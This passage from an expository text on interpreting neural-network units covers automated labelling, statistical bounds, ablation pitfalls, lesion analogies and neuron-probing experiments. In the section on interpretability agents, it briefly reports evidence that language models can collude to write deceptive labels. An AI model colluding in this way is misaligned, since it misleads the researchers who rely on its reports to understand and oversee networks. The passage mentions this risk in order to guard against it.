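A single label for a polysemantic unit tends to be vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows several labels per unit. GPT-4o first reads the texts that activate a unit most and writes long descriptions. It then splits these into single conditions, and a clustering program groups conditions with similar wording. For each group, GPT-4o revises one label for up to five rounds. In each round, it writes eight versions, and the system keeps the one that best predicts the unit's activations.

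Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active units in each of four layers of three open models. Revision raised the average correlation in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The comparison was with the same system without revision, so it measures the benefit of revising but not of giving each unit several labels.

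Some of the gain may also come from choosing the best of up to 40 versions. Suppose 40 versions of a label all have a true correlation of 0.50, and measuring each on a limited set of texts adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best measured score will average about 0.61. On new texts, the chosen version's score would average 0.50, so the final score has to come from texts that weren't used to choose it.

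The system found an average of about five meanings per unit in Llama and between two and three in the other two models. However, it groups descriptions by their wording, so these counts may not match the number of distinct things that activate a unit. For example, GPT-4o first suggested that one Llama unit responded to words such as "Calculate", to symbols in code and to unfinished code. The final list for that unit has six labels, two of which describe the start of a comment in a program, and it no longer includes the suggestion about "Calculate".

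### Making new images from a label

Image generators allow a direct test of whether inputs that fit a label activate the unit. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, build this test into the labelling:

1. Keep a unit only if it responds far more strongly to its best 1% of photographs than to a typical photograph.
2. Take the 20 photographs that activate it most, crop them to the active region and group similar crops. CLIP then picks the two best-matching labels for each group from a fixed list.
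3. Give each label to an image generator and record the unit's response to the new images. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do.

For one unit in a small image classifier, the top photographs suggested two labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Images made from the first label had an activation rate of 98%, while those made from the second had a rate of 26%.

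The labels for ResNet-50 had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best previous method. This is the basis for the claim that the new labels activate their units about 1.5 times as often. But Ji and colleagues discard every label with a below-average rate before averaging the rest. If three labels had rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, discarding the first would raise the average from 60% to 80% without improving any label. Without the verification step, their method averaged 73%, about 1.3 times the CLIP-Dissect rate.

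Discarding bad labels is still useful to someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one, but that person also needs to know how many units lost their labels. A correct label could also fail the test because the generated pictures don't look enough like what it describes. Activation rates were about nine percentage points lower for a network trained on satellite images than for one trained on ordinary scenes, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the generated pictures looked like views from above.

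### How many examples a label needs

An experimenter who compares a unit with 1,000 candidate labels may find one that fits by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how large this effect can be. They treat choosing a label as the reverse of training a classifier, because the experimenter searches for a concept that matches a unit instead of a network that matches a human concept. The standard mathematics of learning from samples therefore applies to both.

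Suppose the score is a share, such as the share of pictures showing a concept that activate the unit. With m candidate labels and n relevant pictures for each, the chance that every measured share is within

r = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

of its true value is at least 1 − δ. The label with the highest measured score is then at most 2r worse than the best label on the list. The guarantee applies only to labels on the list, so if none of them describes the unit, the winner will be wrong too.

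Keeping the error for one label to at most 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 pictures of the concept. For 1,000 labels, it takes about 2,120 pictures of each concept, less than three times as many. Rare concepts are a bigger problem. If only one photograph in 1,000 shows the concept, a random collection needs about 2.1 million photographs to include 2,120 that show it, so it is much easier to search for the concept or generate pictures of it.

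In simulations, accuracy needed the fewest pictures to settle near its true value. But accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. In one simulated case, the label and the unit agreed on 95% of pictures because the concept was usually absent and the unit usually inactive, even though the concept was present in fewer than 2% of the pictures that activated the unit.

Yan and colleagues also measured how stable the labels are. They drew 100 samples from one set of pictures, with some pictures appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and relabelled each unit using each sample. The table shows how often a unit received its most common label.

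| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

A label that changes from sample to sample is hard to trust, so Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a short list of likely labels instead. For ResNet-50, a list that covers 90% of the samples has two or three labels on average. But a stable label can still be wrong, because all the samples come from the same collection. In BERT, for example, the patterns that people saw in units changed from one collection to the next.

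### Failures that scores for one feature can hide

Even an accurate label for one feature can give the wrong idea of how a layer represents something. Kim and colleagues studied 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Each made sense alone, but comparing them showed that the first feature responded to "sta" words except "state", which the second feature had taken over. A random sample of "sta" words might not include "state", so the first feature's score could easily fail to reflect the exception.

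DECODE is a program that helps people find such problems. It shows labels from three language models, with their scores and the texts that activate each feature. Three experts used it for about two hours each. They judged between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference judgments that one of them made with help from a language model. Of the features that responded to texts with nothing in common, a rule based only on scores identified 10% correctly and called 58% well explained. The experts' results, including those from the classifier, were correct for 67% to 87% of these features. However, the experts recognized only 55% to 75% of the features that were well explained, while the rule recognized 84%. The classifier's judgments were much less accurate than those the experts made by hand, so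 the results for all 16,384 features are only rough.

The order in which people see the evidence matters too. One expert read the suggested labels before the texts and later reversed three judgments. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the texts first, then using the suggested labels as a check.

Rewording a text can also deactivate a feature. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that was active for one text stayed active for a paraphrase. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features. For rare features in GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered this rate from 65% to 50%. Common features were much more stable, and the number of features in the autoencoder had little effect.

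A larger k leaves room for more features, but with k at 128, the scores on either side of the cutoff were often almost equal. If a feature's score is 2.00 and the cutoff is 1.99, a paraphrase that lowers the score to 1.98 switches the feature off. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

The autoencoders with a larger k also reconstructed the layer's activity more accurately, so reconstruction error did not reveal the problem. Training features to stay above their closest competitors in paraphrased text raised the share that stayed active by almost nine percentage points.

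A good label can look too broad if the feature misses the cutoff when the text is paraphrased. Recording the feature's score before the cutoff is applied shows whether it responded to the paraphrase but narrowly missed being kept. Paraphrases fairly test only labels about meaning, since a feature that responds to a particular word should stop responding when that word is gone.

### Agents that design their own experiments

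NeuronScope revises its labels using scores on existing texts, while other systems make new inputs and run experiments with them. Liu and colleagues describe MAIA (2024), an agent for vision networks that uses software tools to create images, select examples and improve its description of a unit over several rounds. Kim and colleagues mention two successors to MAIA, OpenMAIA (which uses open models) and SAGE (which studies sparse autoencoder features).

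For the unit that responds to the 20th century, an agent of this kind might start with the description "years" and write sentences containing 1847 and 2013. If the unit did not respond, the agent could try "years in the 1990s", find that 1923 also activated the unit, and then test 1899, 1900, 1999 and 2000 to find the limits. Hubel and Wiesel made the same kind of repeated adjustments in their work on orientation. One of the experts who used DECODE asked for a way to do this by hand, typing in new text to see whether the feature responded.

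According to Kim and colleagues, the main weakness of these systems is that a language model still makes the final judgment, and people may not notice its mistakes. They also cite evidence that language models can work together to write deceptive labels. An agent's report should therefore include the inputs it created and the activations it recorded, so a person can repeat the decisive tests without relying on the agent's interpretation.

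### When to stop revising

Any label improves on the inputs used to revise it, so the final test needs a fixed procedure:

1. Fix the exact wording of the label, what it covers and the precision and recall it has to reach.
2. Collect 200 new inputs that fit the label and 200 that activate the unit, preferably from more than one source. The second group should include weak activations as well as strong ones.
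3. Add 200 near misses that fall just outside the label. For "years from 1900 to 1999", these could include 1899, 2000 and "1,950 people".
4. Run the same inputs through 100 random units from the same layer.
5. Count every label tried, including those that an agent rejected, and allow for that number in the result.

The near misses need a separate score because they are rare in ordinary text and may hardly affect recall measured on a random sample. If the unit activates for many of them, the label is too narrow or doesn't capture what the inputs have in common.

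Testing random units on the same inputs shows whether a result is specific to the unit being described. An activation rate of 90% means little if a typical unit in the layer activates for 85% of the same inputs. Results for groups of units need a baseline too. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on 16 units with relevant labels and got an F1 score of 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random units reached 0.69. Sparse autoencoders with random parts can also perform nearly as well as fully trained ones.

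The formula from Yan and colleagues gives a cautious correction for trying many labels. With 200 inputs and one label, a measured precision of 0.90 means the true value is probably at least 0.80. If the experimenter tried 40 labels on those inputs and reported the best, the lower limit drops to 0.76. It is simpler to choose a label with one set of inputs and test only that label on a new set, which needs no such correction.

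The experimenter can stop once the label passes. If it fails, the experimenter can use the inputs that revealed the problem to revise it, but the revised label needs a new test set. Retesting a unit in a network takes little more than computer time. A physiologist working at Wang and Ponce's pace can show a neuron 600 images in two and a half minutes, but has to prepare the next set while the electrode can still record from the cell.

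Some units may never get a description that passes testing. OpenAI warned that a unit may combine many concepts or respond to something people have no word for. After several failed revisions, it is better to publish the unit's tuning curves and a sample of inputs from every level of activation than a label that predicts its responses poorly.

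## Testing whether the response matters to the network

A label can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use them. The weights leading out of the unit may be close to zero, or later layers may cancel its contribution. To test whether the unit matters, the experimenter has to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

### Ways to change an activation

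Ablation replaces the activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. The value can be zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its activation for another input drawn at random (resampling). Forced activation sets the unit to a high value whether or not the input contains the feature. Swapping, also called patching, copies the activation from one chosen input into the calculation for another, much as Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a false character count.

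The effect of replacing an activation a with a value r is

E = average over inputs of [L(x, with a replaced by r) − L(x)],

where L is the loss, the error score that training reduces. When the question concerns one particular answer, the experimenter can use the log-probability of that answer in place of the loss.

Switching units off (ablation) shows whether the output depends on their response, and forcing them on shows whether the response is enough to produce an effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports both tests in a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, that made pictures of churches and their surroundings. Switching off 20 units that matched trees removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Forcing on 20 door units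 added doors where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, and the doors' size and style depended on where they were. Testing the door units only in the sky would have missed their effect.

### How the replacement value changes the verdict

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and other things, with equal numbers of each. Unit b has an activation of 4 for cats and 0 for everything else. Unit a has an activation of 6 indoors and 4 outdoors, and half the pictures of each kind show indoor scenes. The network answers "cat" when

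s = a + b − 7

is above zero. For cats, s is 3 indoors and 1 outdoors. For other pictures it is −1 indoors and −3 outdoors, so every answer is right.

If the experimenter replaces a with zero, s falls to −3 for cats, so the network never answers "cat" and its accuracy drops to 50%. If the experimenter replaces a with its mean of 5, s is 2 for cats and −2 for other pictures, and every answer is still right. The network needs only a contribution of about 5 from unit a, which the unit supplies both indoors and outdoors, but zero ablation makes it seem that the network has to tell indoors from outdoors to recognize a cat.

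Mean ablation can mislead too. Suppose another network detects cars, which appear in 10% of pictures. Its car unit has an activation of 10 for cars and 0 for everything else, and the network outputs "car" when the activation is above 0.5. The unit's mean activation is 1, so under mean ablation the network outputs "car" for every picture. The table gives the accuracy of both networks.

| Unit | Unchanged | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
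|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor unit | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Car unit | 100% | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters in trained networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation, so they used zero ablation in their other experiments. The car unit shows one way that mean ablation can do more damage.

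Resampling keeps the unit's usual range of values and breaks only the link with the current input, so it is a good way to test whether the information in the response matters. However, it can create combinations of activations that no real input produces. Reporting results for two or three replacement values shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

Loss can also reveal effects that accuracy misses. In the cat network, let the loss be ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is s for cats and −s for other pictures. The average loss is 0.18 before any change. Zero ablation of the indoor unit raises it to 1.52, but mean ablation lowers it to 0.13, so the unit's tuning to indoor scenes is slightly harmful.

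### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose two units both detect cars, and a later unit takes the larger of their activations. Removing either detector changes nothing, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognize cars. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that an experimenter who removes one unit at a time could wrongly conclude that the property these units share is unimportant.

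Some training methods may encourage such copies. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, and storing the same information in several places can limit the effect on the network. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout fractions of 10% to 30%, the networks lost little accuracy on their training data until the experimenters had removed about that fraction of the units. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels.

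A later layer can also compensate for a missing unit without retraining. Suppose units a and c both have an activation of 5 for cars. A later unit computes b = ReLU(c − a), and the output is a + b. Normally b is 0 and a supplies the whole output of 5. If the experimenter sets a to zero, b rises to 5 and the output stays the same. If the experimenter sets a to zero while holding b at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which reveals the role of a. The change in output with b held fixed is the direct effect of a, and the change with b free to respond is its total effect.

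Testing every group of units for redundancy is impossible, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 4 × 10³⁵ groups of 20. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, built up groups one unit at a time, always adding the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on a chosen class the most. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places, removing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. The procedure can still miss two units that matter only together, because removing either one alone does no damage.

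Removing parts of a network can even improve a result. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes circuits extracted for single image categories. As the researchers cut connections, the score for how well a circuit did the original output unit's job first rose, typically peaking at 188% of its starting value with about 13% of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. If so, an ablation that raises the score for one category may remove something other categories need.

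### Selective units and their importance

Researchers have disagreed about whether the most selective units matter most. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity index and the rise in loss when they set the unit to zero. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

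They concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing their preferred inputs, might be misleading. But they pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A good curve detector would have a low class selectivity index, because curves appear in many kinds of object.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations and looked at each class separately. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

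When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops. Suppose removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class. The overall drop is 20/365 ≈ 0.05 points for the selective unit and 1 point for the unselective one, so the unselective unit appears about 18 times as important. This averaging accounts for much of the disagreement, but less of it for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. They have only ten classes, so a 50-point drop in one class would noticeably lower overall accuracy, by 5 points.

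Some class will do badly by chance, which makes picking the worst-hit class a problem. If removing a unit changed 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, at random, the largest drop would typically be 6 or 7 points with 365 classes and 200 test images in each, as in the test on places. It would be about 14 points with 1,000 classes and 50 images in each, as in the ImageNet test. The result for the bed unit is convincing mainly because the damaged classes are places with beds. A typical unit's drop of just over 10 points needs to be compared with the drop expected by chance.

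Zhou and colleagues call class selectivity a good predictor of how much removing a unit harms the class it affects most. Barrett and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original finding, describe the same relationship as significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. The total size of a unit's weights, which can be calculated without measuring tuning, was a better guide to its importance.

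To avoid the problem of chance, Bau and colleagues chose units with one set of images and measured the damage with another. They studied the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a larger classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

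| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other places | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held for the other classes, where removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in whichever class was hit worst, because the researchers named the class before testing on new images. An earlier paper, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), found a similar mixture of units that matter for most classes, for a few or for none.

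Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether the network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized class selectivity during training. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy. When they cut it by a factor of about 20, accuracy fell by only about 2%. In another network, trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. They also found that the selectivity had mostly disappeared, rather than moving from single units to directions in activation space.

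These results undermine the assumption that a selective unit must be important. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and concludes from them that class selectivity in single units may be a red herring. That is too strong for a tuning analysis of a particular network, because a network that could have worked without a bed unit may still depend on the one it has, as the damage to recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms shows.

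### What recordings can predict about interventions

The same question arises for features learned by sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually find the features behind a behavior by checking which ones are active when it occurs, then ablate or steer those features to change the behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the scores used to find features don't in general determine what an intervention will do.

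A simple case from their paper shows why. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the output equals the second unit's activation. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first has no effect on it. Recording more natural inputs can't separate the units, because natural inputs never make them differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention, on average, pushes a layer's activity in a direction in which natural inputs never vary it, then even a perfect record of activations and outputs is compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

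Someone with the network's weights can also calculate gradients. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to a layer's activity and ∇F gives the rate at which the output F rises with each number in the layer, the predicted effect is

α = average over inputs of (Δ·∇F).

With the two identical units, ∇F is (0, 1). Lowering the first unit by 2 gives Δ = (−2, 0) and α = 0, while lowering the second by 2 gives Δ = (0, −2) and α = −2. One gradient calculation per input covers every feature in the layer, whereas ablation requires running the network again for each feature.

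Guo and colleagues tested this on one layer each of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks, including naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They compared the gradient with a linear regression of the output on a feature's strength at the last token. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

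The regression's score looks worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Many of the features were active only at earlier tokens, which the regression didn't read, so it predicted no effect for them. But it also estimated the size of effects poorly. Large regression coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the response that small-scale steering produced. The gradient matched those responses closely but became unreliable for large changes. At five times a feature's highest recorded activation, it was off by more than half for most features.

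In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top feature in a statistical ranking hardly changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. Guo and colleagues selected the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

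They also ablated groups of up to ten features. Groups chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation or regression, for every model and task. This confirms that the gradient finds features whose removal changes the output. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that those features are the only mechanism behind the behavior, or that the behavior requires them. It is sensible to find candidates from recordings, rank them by gradient and then run the most important ablations.

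### Lesions, microstimulation and optogenetics

Physiologists have long asked the same causal question about neurons, with much blunter tools.

| Method | What it changes | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Destroys tissue for good | Usually a region with many thousands of cells | The rest of the brain adapts |
| Microstimulation | Excites cells with a small current from an electrode | Good timing, but an uncertain set of cells near the tip | The current also excites nerve fibers passing through from elsewhere |
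| Optogenetics | Excites or silences cells that make a light-sensitive protein | Good timing and a chosen type of cell, usually many at once | Needs a way to get the gene into the right cells |
| Ablation in a network | Sets any unit or direction to any value | Exact | The replacement value may be unnatural |

Microstimulation can show that activity at a site can change an animal's behavior, but not which of the excited cells caused the change. If an experimenter finds a face-selective neuron and then stimulates through the same electrode, the current also reaches its neighbors. Optogenetics solves part of this problem by restricting the effect to one type of cell. But cells of the same type can have different tuning, so this doesn't isolate the neurons that prefer faces. Barrett and colleagues expected that optogenetics, combined with lasers focused on chosen cells, might eventually make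 single-neuron ablation practical.

Silencing a neuron corresponds to zero ablation. A physiologist can't easily hold the cell at its average firing rate, so a neuron that supplies steady background activity, like the indoor unit in the cat network, may appear to carry essential information. Conversely, if an animal relearns a task in the weeks after a lesion, the damaged tissue may seem unimportant even though the animal relied on it before. In a network, the experimenter can prevent relearning by not retraining, though the existing weights may still compensate.

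Single cells matter visibly in some small nervous systems. According to *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), removing one interneuron in the worm *C. elegans*, or the H1 neuron in a fly, can markedly change the animal's behavior.

### Tests where the mechanism is known

Even a perfectly clean ablation may not explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording tested this by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. A simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors, so the researchers could record from and remove any of them. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors.

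"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game happens to need an operation that another doesn't, but a neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". With different games, the list of transistors that seemed specialized would probably have been different.

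Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves for single transistors, analyzed the wiring and looked for patterns in the chip's overall activity. These methods revealed structure in the data but not how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. The researchers suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because the damage would have shown which parts perform it.

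The study divided neuroscientists. *Science News' What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some of the audience at a workshop called it a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called comparing the chip to a brain "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have far more redundancy than a chip, respond differently on different occasions and change as they learn. A chip can also run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and agreed that it isn't clear whether current methods could ever show how the brain computes.

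Sejnowski's point about software also distinguishes the chip from an artificial network. Engineers designed the chip's adders without any game in mind, while training shapes a network's units for its task, so a unit can specialize in beds. The chip was also less redundant than AlexNet. About 44% of its transistors were each essential to all three games, but when Zhou and colleagues removed single units from AlexNet, no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

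The warning about interpreting lesions still applies. VGG-16 needs its snow unit to recognize ski resorts, but calling it a "ski resort unit" would be the same mistake as naming a transistor after *Donkey Kong*. Ablation shows where a response matters, but the experimenter still needs the tuning analysis to determine what the unit responds to and the weights to explain how the network produces that response.

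Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is being able to replace it with a synthetic part. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, came close to this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They used the weights to trace how the network builds curves out of lines and edges, then wrote their own weights for an artificial version, without any training. The handmade units responded much like the learned ones to the same drawn curves, across a range of sizes and orientations.

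This is much better evidence than a good label, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to reproduce so many tuning curves. But drawn curves are the inputs on which the account should do best. The learned units also respond to some photographs without an obvious curve, and a copy built only from the main idea could miss those responses. A stricter test is to replace the learned units in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the curve detectors.

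A handmade circuit can also serve as a benchmark, because its builder knows what every unit does. Someone else can run a tuning analysis on it and compare the conclusions with the design. In similar tests, Geirhos and colleagues planted circuits that made activation maximization produce a misleading picture, and Korznikov and colleagues found that most types of sparse autoencoder missed the great majority of the features in artificial data.

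Lindsay argues that when researchers already know the answer, that knowledge may guide them to the right conclusion. Handmade examples also tend to contain the tidy mechanisms that people expect, while a trained network may work in a way nobody has thought of. She prefers to test methods on ordinary trained networks and judge each explanation by whether it predicts the result of a new experiment. For the snow unit, one might predict that forcing it on for a photograph of a summer mountain village will make the network more likely to classify the scene as "ski resort", and that forcing on a random unit will not.

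## Using network models to probe biological neurons

A physiologist can show a neuron only a few thousand images, so choosing them well is important. Artificial networks can improve that choice in two ways. An image generator can make new images during the recording, guided by the neuron's responses. Researchers can also train a network to imitate the neuron, run as many experiments as they like on the imitation, and then show the animal the most informative images.

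### Letting a neuron steer the search

In 2019, Ponce and colleagues evolved images for monkey neurons. Their generator, DeePSim, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and an evolutionary search changed the numbers to make a neuron fire faster. DeePSim's images mostly contain textures and patches of color rather than whole objects, so if a neuron's evolved image looks like a texture, it is hard to tell whether the neuron or the generator is responsible.

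Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches side by side at each recording site, one with DeePSim and the other with BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects from 256 numbers. When they tried to reproduce random photographs with each generator, DeePSim's copies were much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

The study covers 154 pairs of searches in two monkeys. A search succeeded if the firing rate in two consecutive blocks of images was significantly higher than in the first two blocks. The table lists the areas in the order that visual signals reach them. Neurons in the last area, the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), typically respond to more complex shapes than those in the primary visual cortex (V1).

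| Area | Successful searches with textures (DeePSim) | Successful searches with objects (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

With only ten sites, a result of no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and two of the object searches in V1 did succeed under a more lenient significance test. But the contrast with the texture searches is too large to be due to chance.

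BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas. In V1 and V4, DeePSim's images overtook them within a few blocks and evoked stronger responses at the end. In PIT, the final responses were about equal, and where both searches succeeded, the BigGAN search took about 18 blocks to achieve 80% of its total increase in response, compared with 22 for the DeePSim search.

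The two generators also differ in design, training and code length, and Wang and Ponce did not test these differences separately. They argue that if DeePSim were simply easier to steer, it would have done better in every area, including PIT. This makes a purely technical explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that PIT neurons respond to objects as such.

### One feature in two pictures

The two searches at a site usually ended with very different pictures. At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. The site might be polysemantic, or it might respond to a small feature that the pictures share, such as the curved edge of the bird's neck.

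Wang and Ponce estimated which parts of each image best predicted the responses and mapped them. The maps for two images from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for images from different sites. When they compared the images using a late layer of an image classifier, the average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites.

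Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond mainly to shared local features, but the evidence supports this only weakly. The similarity scores vary so much that, if they follow a normal distribution, a random pair from the same site is more alike than a random pair from different sites only about 56% of the time. The maps may correlate partly because a site's receptive field covers the same region of both images, whatever the site responds to there. A more direct test would be to show the site only the curved edge from the bird picture.

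The timing of the responses gives clearer evidence that objects matter in PIT. PIT sites responded more strongly to the evolved textures from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more strongly to the evolved objects from 110 milliseconds onwards. The average over the whole response was about the same for both, so it hid this change. V4 sites also responded more strongly to textures early on, but showed no clear difference later.

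Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on units in image classifiers. DeePSim's images produced higher activations in every layer, even the last, where each unit represents a class of object. The gap narrowed in the deepest layers but, unlike in PIT, did not close. Most image classifiers produce one fixed activation per image, so nothing in them corresponds to a neuron's late response, which may partly explain the difference.

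In 55 experiments with four monkeys, the researchers measured tuning curves around the final image of a BigGAN search. They changed the image step by step along 10 to 20 directions in the generator's code. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the curves with significant tuning were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps, which only rise or only fall. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps.

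As with the features that count characters, a ramp may therefore appear only because the range of inputs was too narrow. Physiologists have reported ramp-shaped tuning in neurons that respond to faces, and these results suggest testing whether more extreme faces would eventually lower the response.

### A digital twin of mouse neurons

This kind of search works on one recording site at a time, and researchers can't probe the site further once the recording ends. They can keep probing a digital twin, a network trained to predict the responses of particular neurons. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, built twins of neurons in V1 of five mice and tested the twins' predictions on the same neurons.

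On the first day, the researchers recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse with a two-photon microscope. The mouse saw 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. Each photograph appeared for half a second, followed by a gray screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so showing them all took about an hour and a half.

The researchers trained the twin overnight. Its first part, a small convolutional network, was shared by all the neurons. Its second part had separate weights for each neuron, which determined what part of the image the neuron responded to and how it combined the shared features. Because the mice moved their eyes, the twin also took account of eye position, along with pupil size and running speed. Its predictions reached 78% of the accuracy that noise in the recordings allowed. The researchers then chose 150 neurons per mouse and used the twin's gradient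 to synthesize a "most exciting input" for each. To avoid patterns peculiar to one network, they averaged the gradient over four copies trained from different random weights.

On the following days, they used a three-dimensional picture of the tissue to find the same neurons again and showed the mouse the new images. Many of the synthesized images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. In the textbook model, a V1 neuron instead responds most strongly to a Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The table compares the neurons' recorded responses to the synthesized images with their responses to four alternatives.

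| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Synthesized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image of a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same region | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

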